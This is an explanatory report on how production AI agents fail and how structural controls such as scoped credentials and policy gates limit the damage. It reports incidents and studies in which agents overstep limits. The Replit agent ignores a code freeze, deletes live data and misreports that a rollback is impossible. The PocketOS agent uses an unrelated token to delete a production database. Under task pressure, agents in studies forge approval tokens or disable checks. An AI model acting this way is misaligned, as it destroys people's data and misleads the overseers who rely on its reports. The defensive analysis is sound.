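# How Cascading Errors, Excessive Tool Access and Non-determinism Are Managed in Production AI Agents

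## AI agents in production and the terms used to describe their failures

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that it can plan, use tools and use the results to decide what to do next. A language model on its own only takes in and produces text. It can draft an apology to a customer whose kettle arrived cracked, while an agent can also look up the order and issue a refund. Companies now use agents in production (live systems with real customers, money and records) to answer support requests, change databases, deploy code and carry out scheduled jobs.

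The loop separates an agent from other software that contains a language model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, does not count a system without a loop as an agent. The customer-facing agents that companies described to Reid and colleagues in mid-2026 mostly had narrow jobs, such as extracting figures from submitted documents or answering queries from a handbook. More can go wrong with an agent that can move money.

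### Once round the loop

An online retailer might use a customer-service agent that reads orders and issues refunds. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a blog post from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, uses much the same example. A customer writes that the $40 kettle in her order arrived cracked and that she wants her money back. The harness, which is the software around the model, combines the retailer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each tool, and the customer's message into one long text and sends it to the model.

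The model outputs a short plan and then a request, in a prescribed format, to look up the order. This request is a tool call, and nothing has happened outside the model yet. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Functions* says that the agent requests a call, the company's own code returns a result, and the harness continues. Here the harness runs the order lookup, adds the order record to the text, and sends the whole text back to the model. The model then outputs a tool call for a $40 refund. The harness issues the refund and adds the payment system's confirmation to the text. On the third pass, the model outputs a message to the customer and no tool call, so the harness delivers the message and the loop ends. Everything from the complaint to that message is one run.

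Many runs are longer and less orderly. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an agent that files expense claims. If the company's system rejects a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap and the agent has no record of the cap, it might ask the employee whether to fetch the expense policy before trying again. The model would produce that step in response to the rejection message rather than by following a script. OpenAI says a single turn of its coding agent, Codex, could contain hundreds of tool calls. According to InfoQ (2026), Codex adds every tool call and every piece of the model's reasoning to the prompt before the next pass, so the model works at each step from a record that includes its own earlier output and any errors in it.

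The model proposes the next step. The harness controls what information the model receives and which of its proposals take effect. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, the harness also stores the state of the task and catches and repairs errors. The tools are the programs that reach other systems, such as the order lookup, the refund function and outgoing mail. The credentials are the keys, passwords or tokens that a tool presents to another system to show that it may act. A payment system makes a payment when it receives a valid credential and a well-formed request, but it does not receive the conversation that led to the request.

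### Three ways the refund agent fails

Non-determinism means that the same input can lead to different outputs or actions on different runs. Suppose another customer's kettle stops working 32 days after delivery, and the returns policy gives her 30 days but allows exceptions for faulty goods. The agent may refund her on one run and refuse on another, even though the message, order and policy are the same. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurance agent with the same fault, which approves a claim on one run and denies the identical claim on the next. The paper also distinguishes variation in the result from variation in the steps taken to reach it. For example, the refund agent may pay first and then arrange the return on one run, and reverse the order on another. Both runs end well unless something interrupts them. If the connection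 drops between the two steps, the customer is left with both the money and the kettle in the first case, and with neither in the second.

A cascading error is an error that later steps, agents or systems accept as valid input, so that its effects spread. Suppose the first customer's order included a $400 coffee machine as well as the $40 kettle, and the model mistakes the $440 order total for the price of the kettle. The wrong figure is now in the text that every later pass starts from. The agent refunds $440. The payment system reports success because $440 is a valid amount, the message to the customer confirms it, and the accounts record it. Another agent, which adds up the week's losses on faulty kettles, includes it in a claim against the supplier. No step after the first malfunctions. Longer runs give such errors more chances to start.

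A refund agent needs to read one customer's order and refund it, but the credential behind its tools may allow much more. In a sample from AWS documentation, the token of a user called "refund-agent" carries permission to write refunds, permission to read administrative data, and the role of administrator. The sample only illustrates a data format, but it realistically shows how excess permissions arise, since one broad credential is less work to set up than several narrow ones. With that token and a tool general enough to use it, a wrong tool call could change a price list or delete a customer's account instead of just issuing a wrong refund.

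These failures are worse in combination. A misreading that occurs in one run in 300 will probably not appear in a test of thirty cases. When it does occur, later steps in the agent's loop build on it, and the agent's credentials determine how much damage it can do.

### What is new and what is not

A conventional refund program has none of this freedom. Its authors write out the steps: find the order, find the item, read the price, call the refund function. Given the same order and the same state of the database, the program does the same thing each time. An engineer who hears of a wrong refund can therefore usually feed in the same order, watch the program go wrong and correct the line responsible. (Faults that depend on the exact timing of several processes have always been an exception.)

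A conventional program calls only the functions its programmers wrote into it. If nobody wrote a call that deletes customer accounts, the program will not delete any, even with an administrator's credential. Its excess permissions usually go unused unless the program is attacked or has a serious bug. An agent's model generates tool calls at run time, so the agent could take any action that its tools and credentials together allow. An overly broad credential is therefore more dangerous in an agent than in a conventional program.

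A company can regain some predictability by fixing the sequence of steps in code and using the model only to fill in parts of it. AWS agrees that this is useful for well-understood workflows, but argues that it defeats the purpose of using a model and that model output at any step can reintroduce the same risks. A fixed sequence may still be the better choice for a retailer whose refunds follow three or four patterns.

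Much of the rest is familiar, and the established practices for handling it carry over to agents. Programs have always turned bad inputs into bad outputs. Administrators have long used least privilege to prevent excess permissions, which means giving a program only the permissions its present task needs. Dependencies fail too, and engineers already know the faults that Rabanser and colleagues list, such as timeouts, malformed responses and a database that returns its columns in a new order. Reid and colleagues point out that organisations also have long practice in coordinating imperfect people. They limit what each role can do, stop one person from both initiating and approving a payment, and keep audit trails.

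Ordinary programs keep their commands separate from the data they process, whereas a model receives the retailer's instructions, the order record and the customer's message as one stream of text. The model may therefore follow a sentence in the customer's message that looks like an instruction, and an attack that exploits this is called prompt injection. Wording can also cause failures without an attacker. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that reliably helps a customer who writes "I want to cancel my subscription" but fails one who writes "please end my plan". A model's mistakes also often look like competent work. A program that cannot parse an order tends to stop with an error message, while a model that has misread the order can produce a fluent plan and a correctly formatted tool call for the wrong amount.

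A clerk who misunderstands the returns policy mishandles only their own cases, and at human speed. Reid and colleagues observe that many copies of an agent can run from one specification, so a single flaw repeats across all of them, and that failures can move through a system faster than a person can intervene. Even so, two copies may treat the same case differently. Agents are also not deterred by the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit, which keeps some employees careful.

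### Risk, blast radius and two kinds of control

Risk is likelihood times severity: how probable a harm is, multiplied by how bad it would be. Rabanser and colleagues write it for agents as

risk = P(violation) × E[severity | violation],

the probability that the agent breaks a rule, times the average severity of the cases in which it does. Suppose that the refund agent pays the wrong amount in one case in 200, at an average loss of $40, and that in one case in 100,000 it deletes a table of customer records, at a loss of $500,000. The wrong refunds then cost 20 cents per case on average and the deletions cost $5. The failure that almost never happens carries 25 times the risk.

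An average like this can still mislead, because one deletion may ruin a company that could survive any number of wrong refunds. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because they think an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% should not score well. But their severity scale counts a high-severity violation as only four times as bad as a low-severity one, while in the retailer's case the ratio is 12,500 to one.

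A control can reduce either factor. Reid and colleagues distinguish prevention controls, which make a failure less likely, from recovery controls, which detect a failure under way and limit its consequences. The central term for severity is blast radius, which means everything that one wrong action can damage, given the permissions behind it. If the agent's credential covers only refunds of up to $100 on the order under discussion, a single wrong call can lose at most $100. If the agent has an administrator's credential and suitable tools, the blast radius includes every record that an administrator can change, even though the model, its instructions and the chance of a misreading may be the same in both cases.

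Some controls are advisory, meaning that they are instructions, warnings or policies that work only if the model or person follows them. The retailer might write in the system prompt that the agent must never refund more than $100 without a supervisor's approval. This rule is only part of the text the model receives. It probably makes large refunds rarer, but it cannot block one, and models sometimes depart from plain instructions. In the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic describes the files of standing instructions that users write as "context, not enforced configuration".

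A structural control is a limit enforced outside the model, so it applies whatever the model outputs. One example is a policy check, which is ordinary code that allows, refuses or holds a tool call according to fixed rules. AWS sells a service that does this by passing tool calls through a gateway, which blocks any call its rules do not permit. One sample rule permits refunds below $500. With the retailer's limit set at $100, the gateway blocks the $440 call, whether it came from a misreading, a dishonest customer or chance variation between runs.

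People easily confuse instructions in a prompt with checks in software, because the same words can describe both. Anthropic defines the harness as the instructions and guardrails that a model operates under, and gives the example of a harness that might tell the agent never to submit expenses without the user's confirmation. A company could write that rule into the prompt or enforce it with a software check. Only the check would block a submission that the model issued without confirmation.

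A structural control guarantees only the condition it tests. A $100 refund limit, for example, still allows a $90 refund for a $40 kettle. The control also depends on where the tested values come from. AWS distinguishes facts in a signed token, such as a customer's membership tier, from arguments that the model supplies in its tool call, such as a quantity. Another of its sample rules forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old, but it takes the order date from the tool call. If the model has misread the date, the check will use the wrong date. To enforce the 90-day limit reliably, a retailer needs the check to fetch the date from the order database.

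Human approval combines the two kinds of control. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code lets users write "ask" rules, which make the harness prompt for confirmation whenever the model requests a certain tool. The same rule in the retailer's harness would be structural, since no refund could go out until a supervisor approved it. But her approval protects the retailer only if she opens the order and compares the figures, and after two hundred correct requests in a row she may have stopped doing so. Claude Code also has an automatic mode in which a second model reviews actions instead of the user. The harness can guarantee that this review takes place, but the verdict is still a model's output.

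## Incidents in which AI tools damaged live systems

Four incidents between July 2025 and April 2026 caused damage visible to outsiders. Agents deleted the databases of two small companies, an AWS service went down in one region, and Amazon's shopping site failed several times in a week. Most of what is publicly known comes from people with a stake in the story: customers who had lost data, vendors defending a product, and employees speaking anonymously. Customer and vendor agree on what the agent did in the two deletions, but Amazon and the press disagree about how much AI was to blame for the Amazon incidents.

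### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies. In July 2025 he was trying out Replit, a platform on which users describe an application and an agent writes and runs it. According to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had spent nine days with the agent, building a front end for a database of business contacts. He then declared a freeze, telling the agent to change nothing without his permission. By SaaStr's count, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, but it kept changing code.

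During the freeze, the agent's database queries returned no results, and it ran a command without asking. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes a message in which the agent identified the command as `npm run db:push`. In many web projects, a command with that name changes the database's structure to match the one defined in the code, which can delete tables. SaaStr lost 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

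When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked, as Fortune (2025) and other outlets reported. A model can correctly list its earlier commands if they are still in its input. But its account of why it issued them is new text generated to answer the question, so the claim of panic explains little.

Replit apps at that time kept development data and live customer data in a single database, which Lemkin had not realised. The credential that the agent used for everyday building therefore already gave it access to the live records. The freeze existed only as text in the chat, and SaaStr says that Replit's architecture offered no way to enforce one.

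The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway and it worked, as he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces. SaaStr connects the false answer with the agent's lack of access to Replit's documentation on backups. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data during development work and called this unacceptable. Lemkin's account is the main source for the eleven warnings and the order of events. Within days Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases, and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them. SaaStr welcomed both but doubted that planning mode would enforce a true freeze.

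According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify a production database and reads it only through a read-only copy. If the agent drops a column from the development database, however, publishing the app also drops it from the production database. Replit first flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so this protection depends on the user reading the warning.

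### AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, stopped working in one AWS region (a geographical cluster of data centres). *Incident 1442* (2026), an entry in the public AI Incident Database, places the region in mainland China.

In February 2026, the Financial Times first reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, was involved in a 13-hour AWS outage. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes. Kiro's output called for it to "delete and recreate the environment", and the outage followed.

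Amazon replied that the interruption was brief and "extremely limited", and that misconfigured access controls, "not AI", caused it. The event affected one service in one of 39 regions, and Amazon says no customer asked about it. According to Engadget, the company also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

The two accounts differ mainly over which part of the incident to call the cause. Amazon's statement gives no duration and does not deny that Kiro made the change. Both accounts are consistent with an engineer's role (the set of permissions that AWS attaches to a person or program) allowing more than anyone intended, and an agent using those extra permissions. The broad role made the outage possible and, by the Financial Times's account, the agent's output triggered it. Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary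 script with the same role could have done the same damage. Unlike a script, though, a model can propose a step that nobody wrote down. Deleting and rebuilding an environment is a reasonable repair on a test system, but a model can easily propose it for a live one.

Amazon says Kiro by default asks for authorisation before taking any action. Either the engineer approved the deletion, and a human check failed, or somebody had switched the prompt off. Amazon's statement does not make clear which, and neither it nor Engadget's summary describes how engineers restored the service.

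Amazon employees also told the Financial Times that this was at least the second recent disruption in which the company's AI tools played a central role. Amazon calls the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false", but GeekWire notes that, according to the newspaper, Amazon had acknowledged a second incident. Both statements could be true if that incident did not affect AWS.

Amazon says it added "numerous safeguards" but names only one, mandatory peer review for access to production. It does not say whether it also narrowed the role's permissions.

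### Amazon's retail site, March 2026

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week. The worst lasted about six hours and kept shoppers from checking out or seeing their account details or product prices, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), which draws on the Financial Times.

The evidence that AI was a cause comes from internal documents. The Financial Times, in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, quoted a briefing note about a "trend of incidents" in recent months with a "high blast radius". The note listed several contributing factors, including "Gen-AI assisted changes" and new uses of generative AI that still lacked established safeguards. It did not specify which incidents the meeting would discuss. Roytburg adds that the newspaper saw two versions of the document, and that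 someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. She also cites a note obtained by CNBC in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible, promised "controlled friction" in deployments to the most critical parts of the site.

Amazon responded that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code or AWS.

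These statements contradict each other less than the headlines suggest. The memo described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, whereas Amazon's reply covers a few outages within a week. An engineer who follows a model's advice can also make an AI-assisted change without using any AI-written code, so Amazon can deny that AI-written code was involved without denying that AI-assisted changes were. Amazon does not identify which outage followed from the wiki advice. Roytburg's headline links that advice to the site's crashes, but Amazon's statement does not link it to the six-hour failure.

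According to Amazon, the AI tool changed nothing itself. It gave confident advice based on an old page, and the engineer acted on that advice with their own permissions, so tighter permissions for the tool would have made no difference. Amazon's reply concedes that its systems allowed the error "to have broader impact than it should have", which suggests they lacked a limit on how far any single change could spread, regardless of who or what had suggested it.

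Press reports also claimed that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this to Fortune (2026) and, in its own post, called reports of new approval requirements false. *Governing AI Agents*, an article from Wharton's accountable AI lab, nevertheless presents the extra senior reviews as fact and draws a lesson from them. The only specific change Amazon confirms is an update to its internal guidance, which is an advisory control.

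### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that an agent was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent ran in Cursor, a coding tool, on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the incident to 24 April.

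The agent encountered a mismatched credential and, without reporting the problem, set out to delete a volume (a unit of disk storage) at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It found an access token in a file unrelated to its task and sent a single `volumeDelete` request, which deleted the volume holding the production database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. Railway's account reproduces the same request, so the evidence for it comes from both sides.

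Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he writes that Railway gave no warning that it could also delete storage. He also writes that customers could not limit a token by operation, environment or resource, so every token in effect had an administrator's powers. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, partly disagrees. He says that a token can cover a whole account, one workspace, or a single environment within one project, and that PocketOS's token had the widest scope because the set-up process made that the easiest choice. If he is right, a token limited to staging should have stopped the call. But apart from an option for third-party apps, he lists no token limited to one kind of operation, so Crane seems to be right that he could not have created one for domains alone.

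Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours in case users changed their minds, but its API, the interface through which programs send requests, deleted them immediately. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, first responded that such a deletion should be impossible and that "We have evals for this", meaning automated tests of an agent's behaviour. Abdelwahab describes such tests for Railway's own agent, but they did not apply to a Cursor agent with a valid token.

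Thirty hours after the deletion, Crane believed he had lost three months of data because the newest backup he could restore was that old. On the Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings, and he spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Press stories from this stage describe the data as lost, but on 27 April Crane posted that Railway had recovered it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. Railway says it recovered all of the data. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off-site, and that the request had made the customer's own backups appear unavailable.

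Crane treats the agent's written "confession" as proof that it broke its safety rules. *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"*, a note in The Verge, advises skepticism about such details because the chatbot reported some of them itself. One rule that the agent quoted forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, so the rule did not literally cover a request to a hosting company. A sensible colleague would have seen that it applied in spirit, but PocketOS could rely on it only if the model extended it to a case its author had not written down and then followed it. Another rule, never to guess, did cover the case but is too vague for any software to check.

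Software limits can fail too. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in the enforcement of Plan Mode, which is supposed to restrict the agent to read-only work until the user approves. The agent had deleted files and stopped processes after the user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". If Crane's account is correct, both the user's instruction and the software limit failed to stop the agent.

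Railway now delays every deletion through its API by 48 hours and also delays the deletion of backups. It has promised to make it clearer what each token can access. Crane had asked for more, including a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete alone and backups stored apart from the data they protect. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

### Deletions reported later in 2026

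Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), retells a developer's Reddit post about a July 2026 incident. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. To do this, Prisma needs a "shadow" database, which it wipes and rebuilds as scratch space. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database instead. Prisma emptied all 22 tables and rebuilt them from an outdated set of files, so two tables disappeared altogether.

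The agent then reported the damage unprompted, and the developer recovered much of the content from backups and other copies. That one post is the only source for this account. An instruction to avoid destructive commands, or a policy check that searches for the word "delete", might not have stopped a command named `diff`, but a credential with read-only access to the live database would have.

In the most expensive and least certain of the later cases, an AI agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show, after the production company Mastiff gave it access to a server. The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported the deletion in October 2026. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed that files had disappeared and blamed "the human factor" and a failed backup. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before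 release* reads this as a denial that AI was responsible, but Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* says that TV4's programme director stopped short of ruling AI out. Nobody disputes that the backup failed, and the agent's role would matter much less if it had worked. The raw footage survived, but editors must cut the season again, and the premiere has moved from 22 November to some time in 2027.

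The following month, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update page numbers in some old lecture notes and came back from lunch to find that it had deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that he recovered the files through Dropbox, which keeps copies of the files it synchronises. The incident did not involve a company's live system, but the failure was similar. The agent was given a small editing task but could also delete files, and copies it had not deleted limited the harm.

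### Why incident collections cannot give failure rates

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells software that controls how AI systems use company data, so it has a commercial interest in a high count.

A failure rate cannot be calculated from incident collections, even if they include every failure, because they do not record the runs in which an agent could have done damage but did none. If there had been 10 million such runs, 188 failures would mean a rate of about one in 53,000, compared with about one in 53 million if there had been 10 billion. Those rates would justify very different precautions, and the collections contain no evidence that either is more likely.

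The count of failures is also unreliable. Lemkin and Crane are founders who publicised their own misfortunes. The Cost Explorer interruption became public about two months after it happened, because employees spoke to a newspaper. Amazon says no customers had asked about it. A similar incident at a company whose employees did not talk to the press would not appear in any collection. Stories also spread more easily when they include a dramatic number, as in the headline of TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, about an agent that allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds.

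Entries also inherit the mistakes and disputes of their sources. The AI Incident Database created its Cost Explorer entry in April 2026 from five reports, one of which is Amazon's rebuttal. The entry's description mentions the dispute, but an automatic classification lists the main cause as "AI", so totals based on that column treat the case as settled. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), part of a monitor that classifies news automatically, reports "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got his data back. For PocketOS, the AI Incident Database holds a copy of Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), which gets the date wrong by a day and predicts a recovery lasting weeks.

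This selection also means that the collections cannot show how often instructions or structural controls work. When a policy check blocks a deletion, the event is logged but does not make the news, and when a model follows an instruction, there is even less record of it. The collections therefore consist almost entirely of cases in which any existing controls failed. They do show that explicit instructions can fail in live systems, even instructions as emphatic as Lemkin's.

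Individual cases are useful for tracing how a task led to damage and what would have interrupted it. The missing controls in the table below are inferences from the accounts above. No public account of the two Amazon incidents mentions an AI tool disobeying an instruction, so they provide evidence about permissions and how far a change can spread, but little evidence about whether models follow their instructions.

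| Incident | Instruction that failed | Missing structural control | Control added later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Lemkin's code freeze, repeated in eleven warnings by SaaStr's count | A separate production database that the agent could not change | Separate databases, with read-only access to production for the agent |
| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | None reported; Kiro asks for authorisation by default, according to Amazon | A role limited to the engineer's task | Mandatory peer review for production access, according to Amazon |
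| Amazon retail site, March 2026 | None reported; an engineer followed advice based on an outdated wiki, according to Amazon | A limit on how far one change could spread | Updated internal guidance, according to Amazon; "controlled friction" in critical deployments, according to CNBC; Amazon denies new approval rules |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Rules against guessing and against destructive git commands, as the agent quoted them | A token limited to domains or to staging, and a delay on deletions through the API | A 48-hour delay on all deletions; Railway promised clearer token scopes |

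## Instructions to the model compared with limits enforced outside it

A language model produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next fragment and choosing among the likely ones. A refund limit in the system prompt shifts those probabilities, making a $440 tool call less likely. A policy check outside the model does not change them. The model may output the $440 call as often as before, but the check blocks the refund. Crane made the same point after PocketOS lost its database, calling system prompts "advisory, not enforcing". *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls a rule in a prompt a "Pretty Please" request, which can guide a model's plans but cannot enforce a policy.

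Even a small failure rate produces many breaches at the volumes companies run. Suppose the retailer's agents take 10,000 actions a day that fall under the $100 rule, and the model follows the rule in 99.9% of them. It then breaks the rule 10 times a day, or 3,650 times a year. A $100 cap in code stops all of these breaches unless the code is wrong or the money can leave by another route, such as a gift-card tool that the cap does not cover.

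### How well models follow standing rules

Writing a policy into the prompt makes an agent less likely to break it. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 requests designed to make it break a company policy, such as a limit on the size of transfers. Without the policy in its prompt, the agent carried out a forbidden call in over 98% of these episodes. With the policy, it did so in 13% to 15% of them, and it also refused about 9% of harmless requests.

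The benefit of putting a policy in the prompt depends on the model and on what other information it has. In a test reported in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), adding the policy to the prompt reduced violations from 95.3% to 40.7% of risky cases, although the agent could not see the facts needed to apply it. For example, a rule against refunding accounts flagged for fraud is of limited use if the order record does not show the flag. In *SOCpilot* (2026), a test on 200 security incidents, the same policy text slightly reduced violations by GPT-5.2 but sharply increased violations by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

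In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) studied how coding agents follow instructions in ordinary work. They wrote scripts to check whether the agents' code changes complied with the files of standing instructions that developers had already written for them. Across 6,541 code changes from 268 projects, agents followed the instructions more often than not. But they followed some consistently and others almost never, so an overall rate would describe few individual rules. The retailer's ten breaches a day might likewise all come from one kind of order. The retailer might not find out, because a rules file has no built-in way to confirm that an agent followed it, as *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out.

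Models follow a smaller share of their instructions as the number of instructions grows. The best-known early measurement is *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz et al., 2025), summarised in Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* (2026). Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked 20 models to write a business report that included every word from a list of 10 to 500. When the list had 500 words, the best model included 68% of them. Some models were almost flawless up to a certain number of words and then deteriorated quickly, while others declined steadily from the start.

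In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models and a stricter measure, the share of responses that obeyed every rule. The models wrote short essays under rules such as limits on length, requirements for the closing sentence, and words to include or avoid. Each figure below comes from 160 essays.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
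| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Some decline is expected even if each rule stays equally reliable, because a model that follows each of m rules independently with probability p follows all of them with probability p^m. *StateGate* (2026) derives this exponential decay for rules in a prompt and argues that rules enforced by the surrounding software avoid it. But Sonnet 5's 93.8% at ten rules implies about 99.4% per rule, which would give 77% at forty rules. Eliav observed 23.8%, so each rule became less reliable as others were added. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) attributes part of such declines to conflicts between rules. Eliav's measure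 is strict, since one missing word out of eighty counts as failure, and few refunds involve eighty rules at once. Even so, a retailer that adds a line to the prompt after every mishap makes the earlier lines less reliable.

In long conversations, models can start breaking rules that prohibit something while still following rules that require something. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, ran models through a simulated debugging session with eight formatting rules, some of each kind. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, yet it included a required incident number every time. Gemma 4 31B's compliance barely declined. Across the models, the amount of accumulated text predicted failure, but the number of turns did not. Repeating the rules in time restored compliance.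 Gamage treats formatting rules as stand-ins for security rules, which remains an assumption because a model may well protect a password more carefully than it avoids bullet points. Most safety rules are prohibitions, so if the pattern does carry over, they would weaken in long conversations, and a monitor that checks for required items would not detect this.

Two other studies also found that models followed instructions less reliably as conversations got longer. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested ten open-weight models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite on constraints that had to hold throughout a conversation. According to Kutomanov's summary, accuracy on a single constraint fell by more than 11% over 50 turns, and by more than 38% with several at once. In a randomised trial of a deployed agent that helps people reflect, *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) found that 82% of replies kept to the length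 limit early in a session and 62% after the fifteenth turn. The agent followed vaguer rules much less reliably. The prompt asked for gently challenging questions, but the agent challenged people in only 1.2% of its turns.

A rule is tested hardest when it prevents the agent from finishing its task. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes three tasks that were impossible to complete without breaking a documented rule. In one, the agent had to deploy a new software version, but the release manager had not issued the approval token. The agent could stop and report this, or it could forge the token or disable the check. Three open-weight models broke the rules in 38.9% of episodes. The rate rose to 68.8% when the researchers told the agent to finish the task and reminded it whenever it tried to stop. The same changes raised a commercial model's rate from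 zero to 27.1%.

*Agentic Pressure* (2026) gives an example of how such a violation can develop. An agent must get a traveller to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without flying. It searches the trains, finds that the fastest arrives five hours late, tries again, and then outputs that it will book a flight "as an exception". A refund agent told to resolve every complaint in one conversation would face similar pressure if an angry customer asked for $150 and the limit was $100.

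Rules can also conflict with the task by accident. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents a 278-word rules file. One rule was to implement exactly what each task specified. Another was that certain functions must require an idempotency key, a label that lets a server recognise a repeated request. Codex CLI, running GPT-6.1 Sol, applied the second rule to functions not mentioned in the tasks, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex's reading was defensible, since the file also included an instruction to interpret ambiguous requirements strictly. The retailer would have the same difficulty with a rule such as "be generous with loyal customers".

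These studies are evidence that compliance varies with conditions the retailer does not control, such as how long a customer talks. The retailer's 99.9% calculation should not include their figures, because the researchers chose tempting, impossible or overloaded tasks to get enough violations to count.

### Whether better models make the limits unnecessary

Newer models break rules less often. In Dhuri's study, Claude Code on Opus 5.5 did not try to cross any of the boundaries he set up, although crossing each one would have been a convenient shortcut. If models reached 99.999% compliance, the retailer's ten breaches a day would fall to one every ten days.

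One failure in 100,000 might be good enough for a $100 refund limit, and a company could reasonably leave rules about tone or formatting to the prompt permanently. But the refund agent in the earlier example deleted a table of customer records at that same rate, and at $500,000 each, those deletions cost more than all the wrong refunds combined. Lower failure rates also encourage companies to let agents take more actions, and more valuable ones. And a rate measured in one set-up may not hold in another. In Lee and colleagues' tests, a few added lines of encouragement took the commercial model from no violations to more than one in four.

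### Checks in code, tested

Dhuri also put a gate between three of the agents and a simulated service. The gate checked requests against a fixed list of forbidden ones, with no model involved. He switched off the tools' usual permission prompts. Agents attempted a forbidden request in five of the 90 runs behind the gate, three without the rules file and two with it. All five runs used OpenCode with a DeepSeek model, and the gate blocked every forbidden request. In 45 runs with no gate and a neutral file in place of the rules, such requests reached the service seven times. The numbers are too small to show whether the rules file reduced attempts. The small sample matters less for judging the gate, because it would have refused those requests on any run.

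Blocking a wrong action can also help an agent complete its task. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested this on a simulated airline customer-service desk whose tools carried out any correctly formatted request, including cancellations that the airline's policy forbade. With gpt-4o-mini as the agent, 78% of failures left the database wrong without any error message. The researchers added four checks that compared each proposed change with the policy and the database, and returned a reason when they refused it. The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second set of trials showed almost the same gain. With the newer gpt-5.2, it rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though this result came from few trials and was not repeated. The checks added little in a retail simulation whose tools already enforced their own conditions.

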